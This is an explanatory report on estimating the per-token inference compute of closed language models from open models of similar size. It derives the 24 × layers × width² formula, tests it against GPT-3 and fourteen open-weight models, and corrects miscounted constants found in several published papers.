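# Estimating the inference compute per token of closed language models from open models of similar size

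## What are FLOPs per token, and why must they be estimated for closed models?

The inference compute per token of a language model is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs to read or write one token, a small piece of text. Multiplying this number by the number of tokens in a conversation gives roughly the total compute for that conversation. Anyone can calculate compute per token in a line or two if the model's design is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their main models private, so outsiders have to estimate it. One way is to use the dimensions of a public model that seems about as large.

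People who track AI compute need to know FLOPs per token to estimate how much text AI chips could produce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Energy researchers need FLOPs per token to work out how much electricity a chatbot's reply uses, and forecasters need it to judge how many copies of a model the world's hardware could run at once.

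### Tokens, layers and operations

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model handles, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a comma. The model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, its *parameters*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input. Almost all current language models use a procedure called the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers whose length is the model's *hidden width*. The vector then goes through a stack of *layers*, each of which changes its numbers but not its length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. One trip through the whole stack is a *forward pass*.

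Gemma 4, a family of models that Google released for download in 2026, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. The online primer *Gemma 4* describes a layer as two main parts, plus some steps that take little compute and keep the numbers in a stable range. The first part, *attention*, mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The second part, the *feed-forward network*, works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, transforms it and shrinks it back. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that the largest Gemma 4 model has 60 layers and a hidden width of 5,376, which is the length of each token's vector. The feed-forward network expands that vector to 21,504 numbers, four times the width. The whole model has 30.7 billion parameters.

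Nearly all the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying vectors by tables of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, so a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter for users of Google's JAX software, derives this figure step by step. (Training takes six because the model also has to run a backward pass, at four FLOPs per parameter, to compute how its parameters should change.) The largest Gemma 4 model therefore needs about 61 billion FLOPs per token. This estimate leaves out attention's comparison of the current token with earlier ones, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text, but is small for short texts.

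In this report, FLOP always refers to a count of floating-point operations. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOP/s, for speed in operations per second. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s could in principle do 61 billion FLOPs in about 0.06 milliseconds, but in practice it would take longer because chips rarely run near their peak.

There are two ways to work out how much computation a model has used, both described by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues in their work on training compute. The first is to count the operations that the model's structure requires. The second is to multiply the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by the fraction of that peak they actually reached. The second method requires no knowledge of the model, but it does require the chip time, which is hidden for a closed model. A commercial service runs many customers' requests through the same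 chips at once, and nobody outside the company can see how much of a chip's time went to one person's token. Outsiders therefore have to count operations, which requires a model structure to work from.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter applies to all the parameters of a *dense* model, which uses every parameter for each token. Many models are not dense. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. The model's *total parameters* must all sit in memory, but only its *active parameters*, the ones used for a given token, count toward FLOPs per token.

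The Gemma 4 family includes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model of nearly the same total size. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement recommends the mixture-of-experts model for speed and the dense one for quality. According to Google's specification, the mixture-of-experts model has 25.2 billion total parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active.

| | Dense version | Mixture-of-experts version |
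|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30.7 billion | 25.2 billion |
| Active parameters | 30.7 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Layers | 60 | 30 |
| FLOPs per token (2 × active) | about 61 billion | about 7.6 billion |

The dense model is about a fifth larger but uses eight times as much compute per token. Someone who knew only the smaller model's total size and assumed it was dense would estimate about 50 billion FLOPs per token, more than six times the actual figure.

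The share of parameters that are active also can't be calculated from the number of experts alone. NVIDIA's *gemma 4 26b a4b it* (2026), a catalogue page for the same model, lists 8 active experts out of 128, about 6 percent, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Yet 15 percent of the parameters are active, because every token also uses the parameters outside the routed experts, mainly those in the attention parts.

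### Reading, generating and the key-value cache

A language model handles a request in two phases, the first of which is processing the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, in large batches of arithmetic that use the hardware efficiently.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time. It adds each new token to the end of the text and runs it through the stack of layers before producing the next one, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes in a row. "Reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, also run these passes for the intermediate text.

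Attention makes each new token depend on all the tokens before it, so without stored results a model would have to process the whole text again for every token it generates. Servers avoid this by storing two vectors per layer for each token already processed, a key and a value, which are all that attention uses from earlier tokens. This store is called the *key-value cache*. With it, the model runs a forward pass only for the new token and looks up the keys and values of the rest. A provider can also keep the cache between requests, so that the model does not have to reprocess a long document when a customer sends it again.

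*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $1.50 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.15 for cached input and $9.00 for output. These prices are not proportional to FLOPs. An output token takes about as many FLOPs as a fresh input token but costs six times as much, partly because chips that generate one token at a time spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory.

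### What the developers disclose

Model sizes used to be public. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, traces OpenAI's from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, from The Decoder, notes that GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI withheld. The 1.8 trillion figure is a widely accepted outside estimate that the company has not confirmed. It is also not much help in estimating the size of later models, because Erdil argues that the trend then reversed and that the leading models of late 2024 were about ten times smaller than GPT-4. If so, extending the earlier trend would have overestimated their size by far more than a factor of ten.

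As of late 2026, the companies publish long documents with each release, mostly about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, which covers dataset filtering and the use of reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The section doesn't give the model's parameter count, layer count or width, or say whether it is dense or mixture-of-experts. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which OpenAI prepared under the European Union's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so even a reliable figure for a predecessor would not carry over.

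OpenAI discloses more about its open-weight models than about its closed ones. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the company's two open-weight models as mixture-of-experts transformers. The closed models may well share this design, but a company can have good reasons to build a small free model differently from its flagship.

Even less is public about Anthropic's models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, on the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lists both the parameter count and the architecture as undisclosed. Anthropic's documents do show that there are fewer models to estimate than product names. The *Claude Fable 5* card states that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying weights, with extra safeguards on Fable. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 again describes two configurations of one model,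 so a forward pass takes the same compute under either name.

Google has disclosed the most, at least for Gemini 3, the generation before Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) confirms that the model is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and says this design helps "decouple total model capacity from computation and serving cost per token". Even if the total size of Gemini 3 Pro leaked, then, it would not reveal the compute per token. The card does not give the total or active parameter count, the number of experts, the number of layers or the width.

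The model cards for Google's cheaper Flash models lead back to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes the model as a descendant of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. These links don't establish the Flash models' sizes, because a model can inherit its design from a much larger one.

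### The estimate in four steps

Missing operation counts are an old problem. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* remarks that authors mostly leave them out even when they describe their models fully, and it supplies a table of common layer types from which readers can work the count out. With closed models the description is missing too. The method examined here fills that gap with someone else's description:

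1. **Guess the size.** The evidence is indirect: prices, speeds, leaks, or the model's own answers.
2. **Choose a stand-in.** Find an open-weight model of about the guessed size and copy its layer count, L, and hidden width, d.
3. **Apply the formula.** Compute 24 × L × d², which is the rule of two FLOPs per parameter applied to a standard transformer layer.
4. **Multiply by tokens.** The result for one token, times the number of tokens read and generated, gives the compute for a reply, a day's traffic or a year's.

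Suppose an analyst believes that a closed model has about 30 billion parameters and wants to estimate the compute for a 1,500-token prompt with a 500-token reply. The dense Gemma 4 model is a natural stand-in. Its 60 layers and width of 5,376 give 24 × 60 × 5,376², or about 42 billion FLOPs per token. For all 2,000 tokens, the total is about 83 trillion FLOPs.

The estimate of 42 billion FLOPs per token is about a third less than the 61 billion that follows from the stand-in's actual parameter count. The formula assumes standard layers, and Gemma's layers hold more parameters than that. The third step can therefore introduce an error even when the first two are done perfectly.

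The analyst must also choose between a dense and a mixture-of-experts stand-in. If the closed model resembles Gemma's mixture-of-experts version, which is also close enough to 30 billion parameters for this kind of guess, the same conversation takes about 15 trillion FLOPs, less than a fifth of the estimate. The analyst knows which kind to use for Gemini 3 Pro, but has to guess this too for GPT-6 Astra.

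A stand-in is useful because people who guess a closed model's size often guess its total parameters, or don't specify whether they mean total or active. The stand-in then supplies an assumption about how much of the model each token uses. An analyst with a good estimate of the *active* parameters could double it and skip steps two and three, but would still need a layer count and a width, which the stand-in also supplies, to work out the compute for attention over a long prompt or the memory the key-value cache takes up. The drawback of using a stand-in is that the guessed size does not appear in the formula and affects the estimate only through the choice of stand-in. Because the formula squares the width, a stand-in that has the right number of layers but is 10 percent too wide makes the estimate 21 percent too high.

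## Where does 24 × layers × width² come from?

The formula applies the rule of two FLOPs per parameter to one particular layer design. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and compute grow. The researchers trained a wide range of models and needed a quick way to calculate each model's compute from its dimensions. Their table of parameters and FLOPs per token for each operation in a transformer is enough to derive the formula.

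### From one matrix to a whole model

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter holds for a matrix of any shape. A matrix with m rows and n columns has mn parameters, and multiplying a vector by it takes about mn multiplications and mn additions.

Attention in a standard layer uses four d × d matrices, which have 4d² parameters in total. Three of them turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far to set how much weight each token gets, then adds up their values in those proportions. The fourth matrix, the output projection, transforms the result before the layer adds it back to the token's vector. Models divide this work among parallel "heads" (96 in GPT-3), but the heads' widths add up to d, so the division doesn't change the parameter count.

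The feed-forward part has two matrices. One expands the vector from d numbers to 4d and the other shrinks it back to d. Each holds 4d² parameters, so the pair holds 8d², twice as many as attention. The rest is addition and multiplication:

- Parameters per layer: 4d² + 8d² = 12d²
- Parameters in all layers: N = 12 × L × d²
- FLOPs per token: 2 × N = 24 × L × d²

Kaplan and colleagues also give a more general formula, N = 2 × d × L × (2a + f), where a is the width of the attention part and f is the width of the feed-forward part. When a = d and f = 4d, it reduces to 12 × L × d².

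### A check on GPT-3

OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020): 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a feed-forward part four times as wide. The square of 12,288 is about 151 million, which gives these costs:

| Part of the layer | Parameters per layer | FLOPs per token, all 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 3d² | 87.0 billion |
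| Output projection | d² | 29.0 billion |
| Feed-forward matrices | 8d² | 231.9 billion |
| Total | 12d² | 347.9 billion |

The total is about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, 0.6 percent less than twice the advertised 175 billion parameters. The difference comes from parameters outside the layers and from rounding. The layers hold 173.9 billion parameters. GPT-3 also has a table with one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and another with one vector for each of 2,048 positions in the text. These tables bring the sum to 174.6 billion, the figure in the paper's appendix, which OpenAI rounded to 175 billion.

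The match also holds for models other than GPT-3. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to compare ten models that companies offered as paid services, and lists each model's layers, width and parameters. For the seven models with 50 billion parameters or more, 12 × L × d² comes within 3 percent of the listed size. One of them is a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. In 2023, analysts could still look up these numbers for some commercial models, so they didn't need to use open models as stand-ins for them.

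For a standard dense model, then, knowing the layer count and width doesn't improve a FLOPs estimate if the parameter count is already known. The formula depends only on the product L × d², so models of very different shapes can need about the same compute per token. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288, and its prediction error was within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The formula gives 2.6 billion FLOPs per token for the first and 2.9 billion for the second. A stand-in with the wrong shape can therefore give the right FLOPs estimate if the errors in its depth and width offset each other.

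### From one token to a training run

The backward pass in training takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that for each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass has to calculate how the error depends on the matrix's inputs and how it depends on its parameters, and each calculation takes another multiplication of the same size. The two passes together take six FLOPs per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs. For GPT-3, 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³, the total that OpenAI reports.

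In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using total parameters would give a figure 31 times as high.

Authors also differ on whether N includes the vocabulary table. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's group left it out, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it in their 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. For a model as large as GPT-3, the choice changes the compute estimate by less than half a percent.

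### What the formula assumes

The figure of 24 holds only under certain conditions:

- Keys and values are full size. The formula counts a d × d matrix for each, and many newer models use smaller ones.
- The feed-forward part is four times as wide as the model and has two matrices. "Gated" versions, now common, add a third.
- There are no experts, so every token uses every parameter.
- The text is short. Comparing a token with the i tokens before it adds 4 × L × d × i FLOPs, according to Narayanan and colleagues. At GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens this adds just under 3 percent, but current models accept far longer texts.
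- The output vocabulary layer, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token, costs nothing.

The last assumption causes little error for large models but a great deal for tiny ones. The output layer takes 2 × d FLOPs for each entry in the vocabulary, which in GPT-3 comes to about 1.2 billion per token, or 0.4 percent of the total. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares parameter counts with and without this layer for 16 small models. Leaving it out makes the count 8 percent too low for a model with 902 million parameters and 94 percent too low for one with 5 million. A service can also skip most of this work when it reads a prompt. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) counts the output layer once for the whole prompt, because only the last position has to predict a new token, and then once for each token of the reply.

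The formula also ignores every operation that isn't a matrix multiplication, such as normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) reports that matrix multiplications account for over 99 percent of FLOPs. The code in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) roughly estimates normalisation and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward part at a combined 94 × width FLOPs per layer. In GPT-3 that would be 0.03 percent of the total.

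### Why other constants appear in print

Some papers get a different constant because they count different things. *FiDO* (2022) counts only multiplications, which halves 24 to 12. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, counts each multiplication and addition pair as two FLOPs, because chip makers usually report performance that way. Someone who divides a chip's advertised speed by a multiplications-only count will expect twice as many tokens as the chip can produce. The Megatron-LM paper's constant of 96 is also correct, but for training. To save memory, its training setup runs the forward pass a second time before the backward pass, which brings the total to four times the work of a single forward pass.

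Other constants are mistakes. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy that language models use on NVIDIA's H100 chips. It uses six FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass, citing Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups. But the Kaplan paper gives two for the forward pass and six for training, which includes the backward pass. Inference has no backward pass, so the compute part of the energy estimate is three times too high. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the paper's simplified method gives 218 millijoules per output token. The correct constant would give 73. Comparisons between dense models still hold, because the same factor inflates all their estimates.

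Vartziotis and colleagues compared their full method, which adds the energy of moving data in and out of memory, with measurements of four models. The estimates were off by 5 to 27 percent. This is weaker support for the constant than it seems, because they had fitted the memory terms to energy measurements from the same study after subtracting the compute energy. If the compute term is too high, the fitted memory terms will be lower to compensate. The measurements also don't favour six over two. For the 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the six to a two turns a 27 percent overestimate into a 23 percent underestimate.

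A subtler mistake makes the constant too low. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) subtracts 4 × L × d² from 24 × L × d² to allow for the key-value cache, which leaves 20 × L × d², or about 1.66 FLOPs per parameter. The subtracted amount is the compute needed to produce one token's keys and values in every layer, with two d × d matrices per layer and two FLOPs per parameter. Even with a cache, the model still has to do this computation for the token it is processing.

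Suppose the model is processing token 100. The cache holds keys and values for tokens 1 to 99, but not for token 100, because its key and value depend on its vector at each layer, which the model is only now computing. The model needs a query to compare token 100 with the other tokens. It also needs token 100's key and value, since attention includes the current token and later tokens will attend to it. The model therefore has to multiply by all four attention matrices, and the cost is the full 24 × L × d². The appendix to Narayanan and colleagues' paper lists these operations for a single new token and reaches the same total, plus the cost of attending to earlier text. *LEAP-LLM* likewise counts two FLOPs per parameter in the layers for every token generated with a cache.

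The cache saves nearly all the work on tokens 1 to 99. That work covers every layer, because a token's key in layer 50 depends on the vector output by layer 49. The old results can be reused because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change them. The forum thread *Understanding FLOPs-per-token estimates from OpenAI's scaling laws* describes a check of this on GPT-2 with two sentences, "This is an awesome prompt" and "This is an awesome feature". The model's final vectors matched at every position except the last.

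Another poster in the thread had calculated GPT-3's compute for a query as if there were no cache, multiplying 2,048 input tokens by 1,024 output tokens and by 175 billion. The result, about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, implied a computing cost of $0.43 for a query that OpenAI sold for about $0.18. The poster suspected a mistake and later realized that the two token counts should be added. That gives 3,072 tokens at 350 billion FLOPs each, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than a three-hundredth of the first figure.

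Yuan and colleagues' formula for a whole answer contains the same error. After the deduction for the cache, it multiplies the compute for each generated token by that token's position in the text, as if the model processed all the earlier tokens again. At their average lengths of 66 tokens for questions and 130 for answers, the formula gives about 73 times the correct amount of compute. The deduction has a much smaller effect, lowering the compute per token by only 17 percent.

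Even so, the total they publish looks reasonable, seemingly because two errors nearly cancel. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for generating answers to 7,473 training questions. Their formula gives about that total for one answer per question, but the computing hours they list beside it are for 100 answers per question. A correct count for 100 answers is about 1.9 × 10¹⁸, so the formula's overcount by a factor of 73 seems to make up for most of the missing factor of 100.

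A similar coincidence hides an error in a worked example by Epoch AI, which counts the parameters of the original 2017 transformer. The model's width is 1,024, so each attention part should have 4 × 1,024², or 4.2 million, parameters. Each of the 16 heads takes the full vector of 1,024 numbers as input and outputs 64, but the example sets the input to 64 as well, so it counts only 1.2 million parameters. Its total is still close to the published 213 million because it also counts the vocabulary table three times, while the model stores one table and uses it in all three places.

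## How closely does the formula match open models whose compute is known?

Anyone can test the formula on an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model's dimensions and usually its number of active parameters. Doubling the active parameters gives the actual compute per token, except for the compute used to compare the token with earlier text, which the formula also omits. Dividing the formula's estimate, 24 × L × d², by the actual compute gives a ratio that would be 1 if the formula were exact. For the fourteen models below, the ratio ranges from 0.49 to 1.30.

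Most of the figures come from the developers. Meta's are in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and OpenAI's are in the gpt-oss model card by Agarwal and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives parameter counts for DeepSeek's V3 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two newer models. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the size of its K2 model. K2's layer count and width are in a copy of the company's project page, also titled *Kimi K2*, and the newer model's figures are in the model card *Kimi K3*. Figures for the smallest mixture-of-experts model are in AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE*.

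The dimensions of two models from the French company Mistral come from indirect sources. Those of Mistral Large 2411 are from a configuration file that bartowski reposted in *Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411-exl2*, and its parameter count of 123 billion is the sum of the sizes of the matrices in that file. The layer count and width of Mistral Large 3 are from ApX, a third-party model directory.

| Model | Layers | Width | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | 24 × L × d² (billion FLOPs) | 2 × active (billion FLOPs) | Ratio |
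|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2411 (dense) | 88 | 12,288 | 123 | 123 | 319 | 246 | 1.30 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 1,000 | 32 | 75.2 | 64 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 | 37 | 75.2 | 74 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 126 | 16,384 | 405 | 405 | 812 | 810 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61 | 7,168 | 673 | 39 | 75.2 | 78 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 80 | 8,192 | 70 | 70 | 129 | 140 | 0.92 |
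| Llama 3 8B (dense) | 32 | 4,096 | 8 | 8 | 12.9 | 16 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 1,600 | 49 | 75.2 | 98 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 117 | 5.13 | 7.17 | 10.3 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 (dense) | 60 | 5,376 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 41.6 | 61.4 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 284 | 13 | 17.3 | 26 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 20.9 | 3.61 | 4.78 | 7.22 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 2,800 | 104 | 115 | 208 | 0.55 |
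| Instella-MoE | 27 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.8 | 2.72 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

Only four of the fourteen estimates are within 10 percent of the actual compute. Two are too high, by 18 and 30 percent, and the other eight are too low by 19 percent or more. The estimates for all four models from 2026 (the two DeepSeek-V4 models, Kimi K3 and Gemma 4) are 23 to 45 percent too low. An analyst who checked the formula only on Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would trust it far too much.

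Still, the actual compute of these models varies by a factor of 145, and the formula is never off by much more than a factor of two. Estimating compute as twice the total parameter count is far less accurate for mixture-of-experts models. For Kimi K2, it would give 2 trillion FLOPs per token, 31 times the actual figure. Adding experts to a layer raises the total parameter count without changing L or d, so it doesn't inflate the formula's estimate.

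The published parameter counts don't all include the same components. Mistral (2025) gives Mistral Large 3 as 675 billion parameters with 41 billion active. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* shows that these figures include 2.5 billion parameters for processing images, which aren't used for text. The table counts only the language model; with 41 billion active parameters, the ratio would be 0.92 instead of 0.96. Agarwal and colleagues leave the input vocabulary table out of their active count, since looking up a vector takes no arithmetic, but the headline sizes of dense models include it. For the larger models, these differences are much smaller than the errors in the lower half of the table.

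### A formula for current layers

The constant 24 assumes a layer like GPT-3's, but most newer models differ from GPT-3 in both attention and the feed-forward part. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives faster inference and a smaller key-value cache as the reasons for using it. A *gated* feed-forward part expands the vector with each of two matrices, multiplies the two results number by number, and then shrinks the product back to width d with a third matrix.

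Counting the matrices gives a more general formula:

- Attention parameters per layer: 2 × d × (a + c)
- Active feed-forward parameters per layer: 3 × d × e × f
- FLOPs per token, all layers: 2 × L × d × (2a + 2c + 3ef)

Here a is the combined width of the query heads, and c is the combined width of the key heads, which equals that of the value heads. The width of one feed-forward network or expert is f, and e is the number of them that each token uses, including any shared experts. In a dense model, e is 1. The output vocabulary layer requires additional compute.

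The formula leaves out the router, the small matrix that scores the experts for each token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 1.8 million router parameters per layer in DeepSeek-V3. The experts that a token uses have 396 million per layer.

Dividing each layer's active parameters by d² makes models of different widths comparable.

| Model | Attention (× d²) | Active feed-forward (× d²) | Sum |
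|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed by 24 × L × d² | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 2.17 | 7.00 | 9.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.64 | 7.71 | 11.36 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2.13 | 9.75 | 11.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.25 | 10.50 | 12.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.20 | 12.00 | 15.20 |

Llama 3 405B matches the formula because two departures from the standard layer nearly cancel. It has 128 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so its key and value matrices are a sixteenth of the standard size. This removes 1.875 × d² parameters from attention. The feed-forward part is 53,248 numbers wide, or 3.25 times the model's width instead of the standard four. But it has three matrices instead of two, so it has 9.75 × d² parameters, 1.75 × d² more than the standard. Overall, the layer is about 1 percent smaller than the formula assumes.

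The match gets worse in the smaller Llama models, which share the same basic design. The 70-billion-parameter model has a feed-forward part 3.5 times as wide as the model, and its key and value matrices are an eighth of the standard size. Each layer therefore has 12.75 × d² parameters, and the estimate is 8 percent too low. The 8-billion-parameter model has 13 × d² parameters per layer. Its layers hold about 7 billion parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the input and output vocabulary tables, which add to the shortfall. Leaving out the input table, which requires no arithmetic, would raise the ratio of the estimate to the actual figure from 0.81 to about 0.86.

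Mistral Large 2411 and Gemma 4 show how far a dense model can depart from the formula. The Mistral model's feed-forward part is 28,672 numbers wide, the same as in Llama 3 70B, but the model is one and a half times as wide. Its feed-forward part therefore has only 7 × d² parameters, not enough to make up for the small key and value matrices, and the estimate is 30 percent too high. Gemma's feed-forward part is four times as wide as the model. Its three matrices therefore have 12 × d² parameters, as many as the formula allows for the feed-forward part and attention together.

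### Where several active experts break the match

The gpt-oss models allow a complete check because Agarwal and colleagues list parameters by component. The larger model has 114.71 billion feed-forward parameters, spread over 36 layers with 128 experts each. That makes 24.9 million per expert, the size of three matrices of 2,880 by 2,880, so each expert is exactly as wide as the model. Every token uses four experts:

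- Active experts: 4 × 3 × 2,880² × 36 = 3.58 billion parameters
- Attention, with 64 query heads and 8 key heads of width 64: 0.96 billion
- Output layer, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens: 0.58 billion

The sum is 5.12 billion, against a published figure of 5.13 billion. The original formula gives 12 × 36 × 2,880² parameters, or 3.58 billion, which is exactly the number in the experts alone. Attention and the output layer account for the 30 percent shortfall. The output layer alone is 11 percent of this model's compute, compared with 0.4 percent in GPT-3, because gpt-oss combines a narrow design with a large vocabulary.

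Within the gpt-oss family, the formula estimates relative compute better than absolute compute. The two models have the same width and use the same number of experts per token. The larger one has 5.6 times as many total parameters, mostly because it stores 128 experts per layer instead of 32, but it needs only 1.4 times as much compute per token. The formula gives a ratio of 1.5.

Instella-MoE has the largest error. AMD describes a model with 27 layers and a width (d) of only 2,048, in which each token uses two shared experts and six of 64 routed ones. If nearly all of its 16 billion parameters were in experts, each expert would have about 9 million, and the eight that a token uses would have about 72 million per layer. That is about 17 × d², already well above the formula's 12 × d². Attention and the vocabulary tables bring the total to about 25 × d² per layer, twice the formula's value.

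The general formula also shows that, for a model with attention like that of Llama 3 405B, 24 × L × d² is right when the combined width of the active feed-forward networks, e × f, is about 3.3 times the model's width. This ratio is 3.25 for Llama 3 405B, 2.3 for Mistral Large 2411 and 4 for gpt-oss-120b. The transformer design doesn't fix the ratio, and a developer can raise it just by sending each token through one more expert.

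### Four models with 61 layers and a width of 7,168

DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all have 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The formula gives 75.2 billion FLOPs per token for each, although the largest has 2.4 times as many total parameters as the smallest.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts used per token × width of each | Combined width | Actual FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
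| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 9 × 2,048 | 18,432 | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 9 × 2,048 | 18,432 | 74 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 673 billion | 5 × 4,096 | 20,480 | 78 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 7 × 3,072 | 21,504 | 98 billion |

DeepSeek-V3's layer dimensions explain why the formula matches it. The attention part of each layer computes keys and values from a short compressed vector and has 187 million parameters, a little less than the standard 4 × d². The first three layers have an ordinary gated feed-forward part with a width of 18,432. In the other 58 layers, each token uses eight routed experts and one shared expert, each 2,048 wide, for the same total width of 18,432. Every layer therefore has about 583 million active parameters, which comes to 35.6 billion over 61 layers. The output layer brings the total to 36.5 billion, close to the published 37 billion.

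Kimi K2 is about 50% larger than DeepSeek-V3 but needs less compute per token. Both models use nine experts in each layer for every token, and each expert has 44 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 stores 257 experts in each of 58 layers, about 656 billion parameters in all, while Kimi K2 stores 385 in each of 60 layers, about 1,017 billion. Kimi K2's additional experts don't increase its compute per token.

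Kimi K2 also has 64 attention heads, half as many as DeepSeek-V3. If the other attention dimensions are the same, this removes about 86 million parameters per layer, or 5.2 billion in total, which accounts for the difference between DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and Kimi K2's 32 billion. The number of heads doesn't appear in 24 × L × d² either, so the formula overestimates Kimi K2's compute by 18 percent.

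The general count supports the third-party listing for Mistral Large 3. Five experts with a width of 4,096 give 8.6 × d² active feed-forward parameters per layer. If its attention is the same size as DeepSeek-V3's, the model would have about 39 billion active parameters including the output layer, which matches NVIDIA's figure for the language model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro departs from the formula in both parts of the layer. Its active experts have 9 × d² parameters per layer, or 28 billion over the whole model. That leaves about 21 billion of its 49 billion active parameters, mostly for attention, which has only 11.4 billion in DeepSeek-V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model has 128 query heads that are each 512 numbers wide. Their combined width of 65,536 is nine times the model's width, whereas the original formula assumes that the two are equal. DeepSeek reduces the number of parameters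 this requires by computing the queries from a compressed vector of 1,536 numbers, but attention still has roughly 6 × d² parameters per layer instead of the formula's 4 × d².

An analyst who used the number of layers and width of any of these four models as a stand-in would get the same estimate whether the closed model had 671 billion parameters or 1.6 trillion. The error is modest here, since the actual figures lie between 64 and 98 billion FLOPs, but only because these developers happened to choose similar active feed-forward widths, between 2.6 and 3 times the width of the model.

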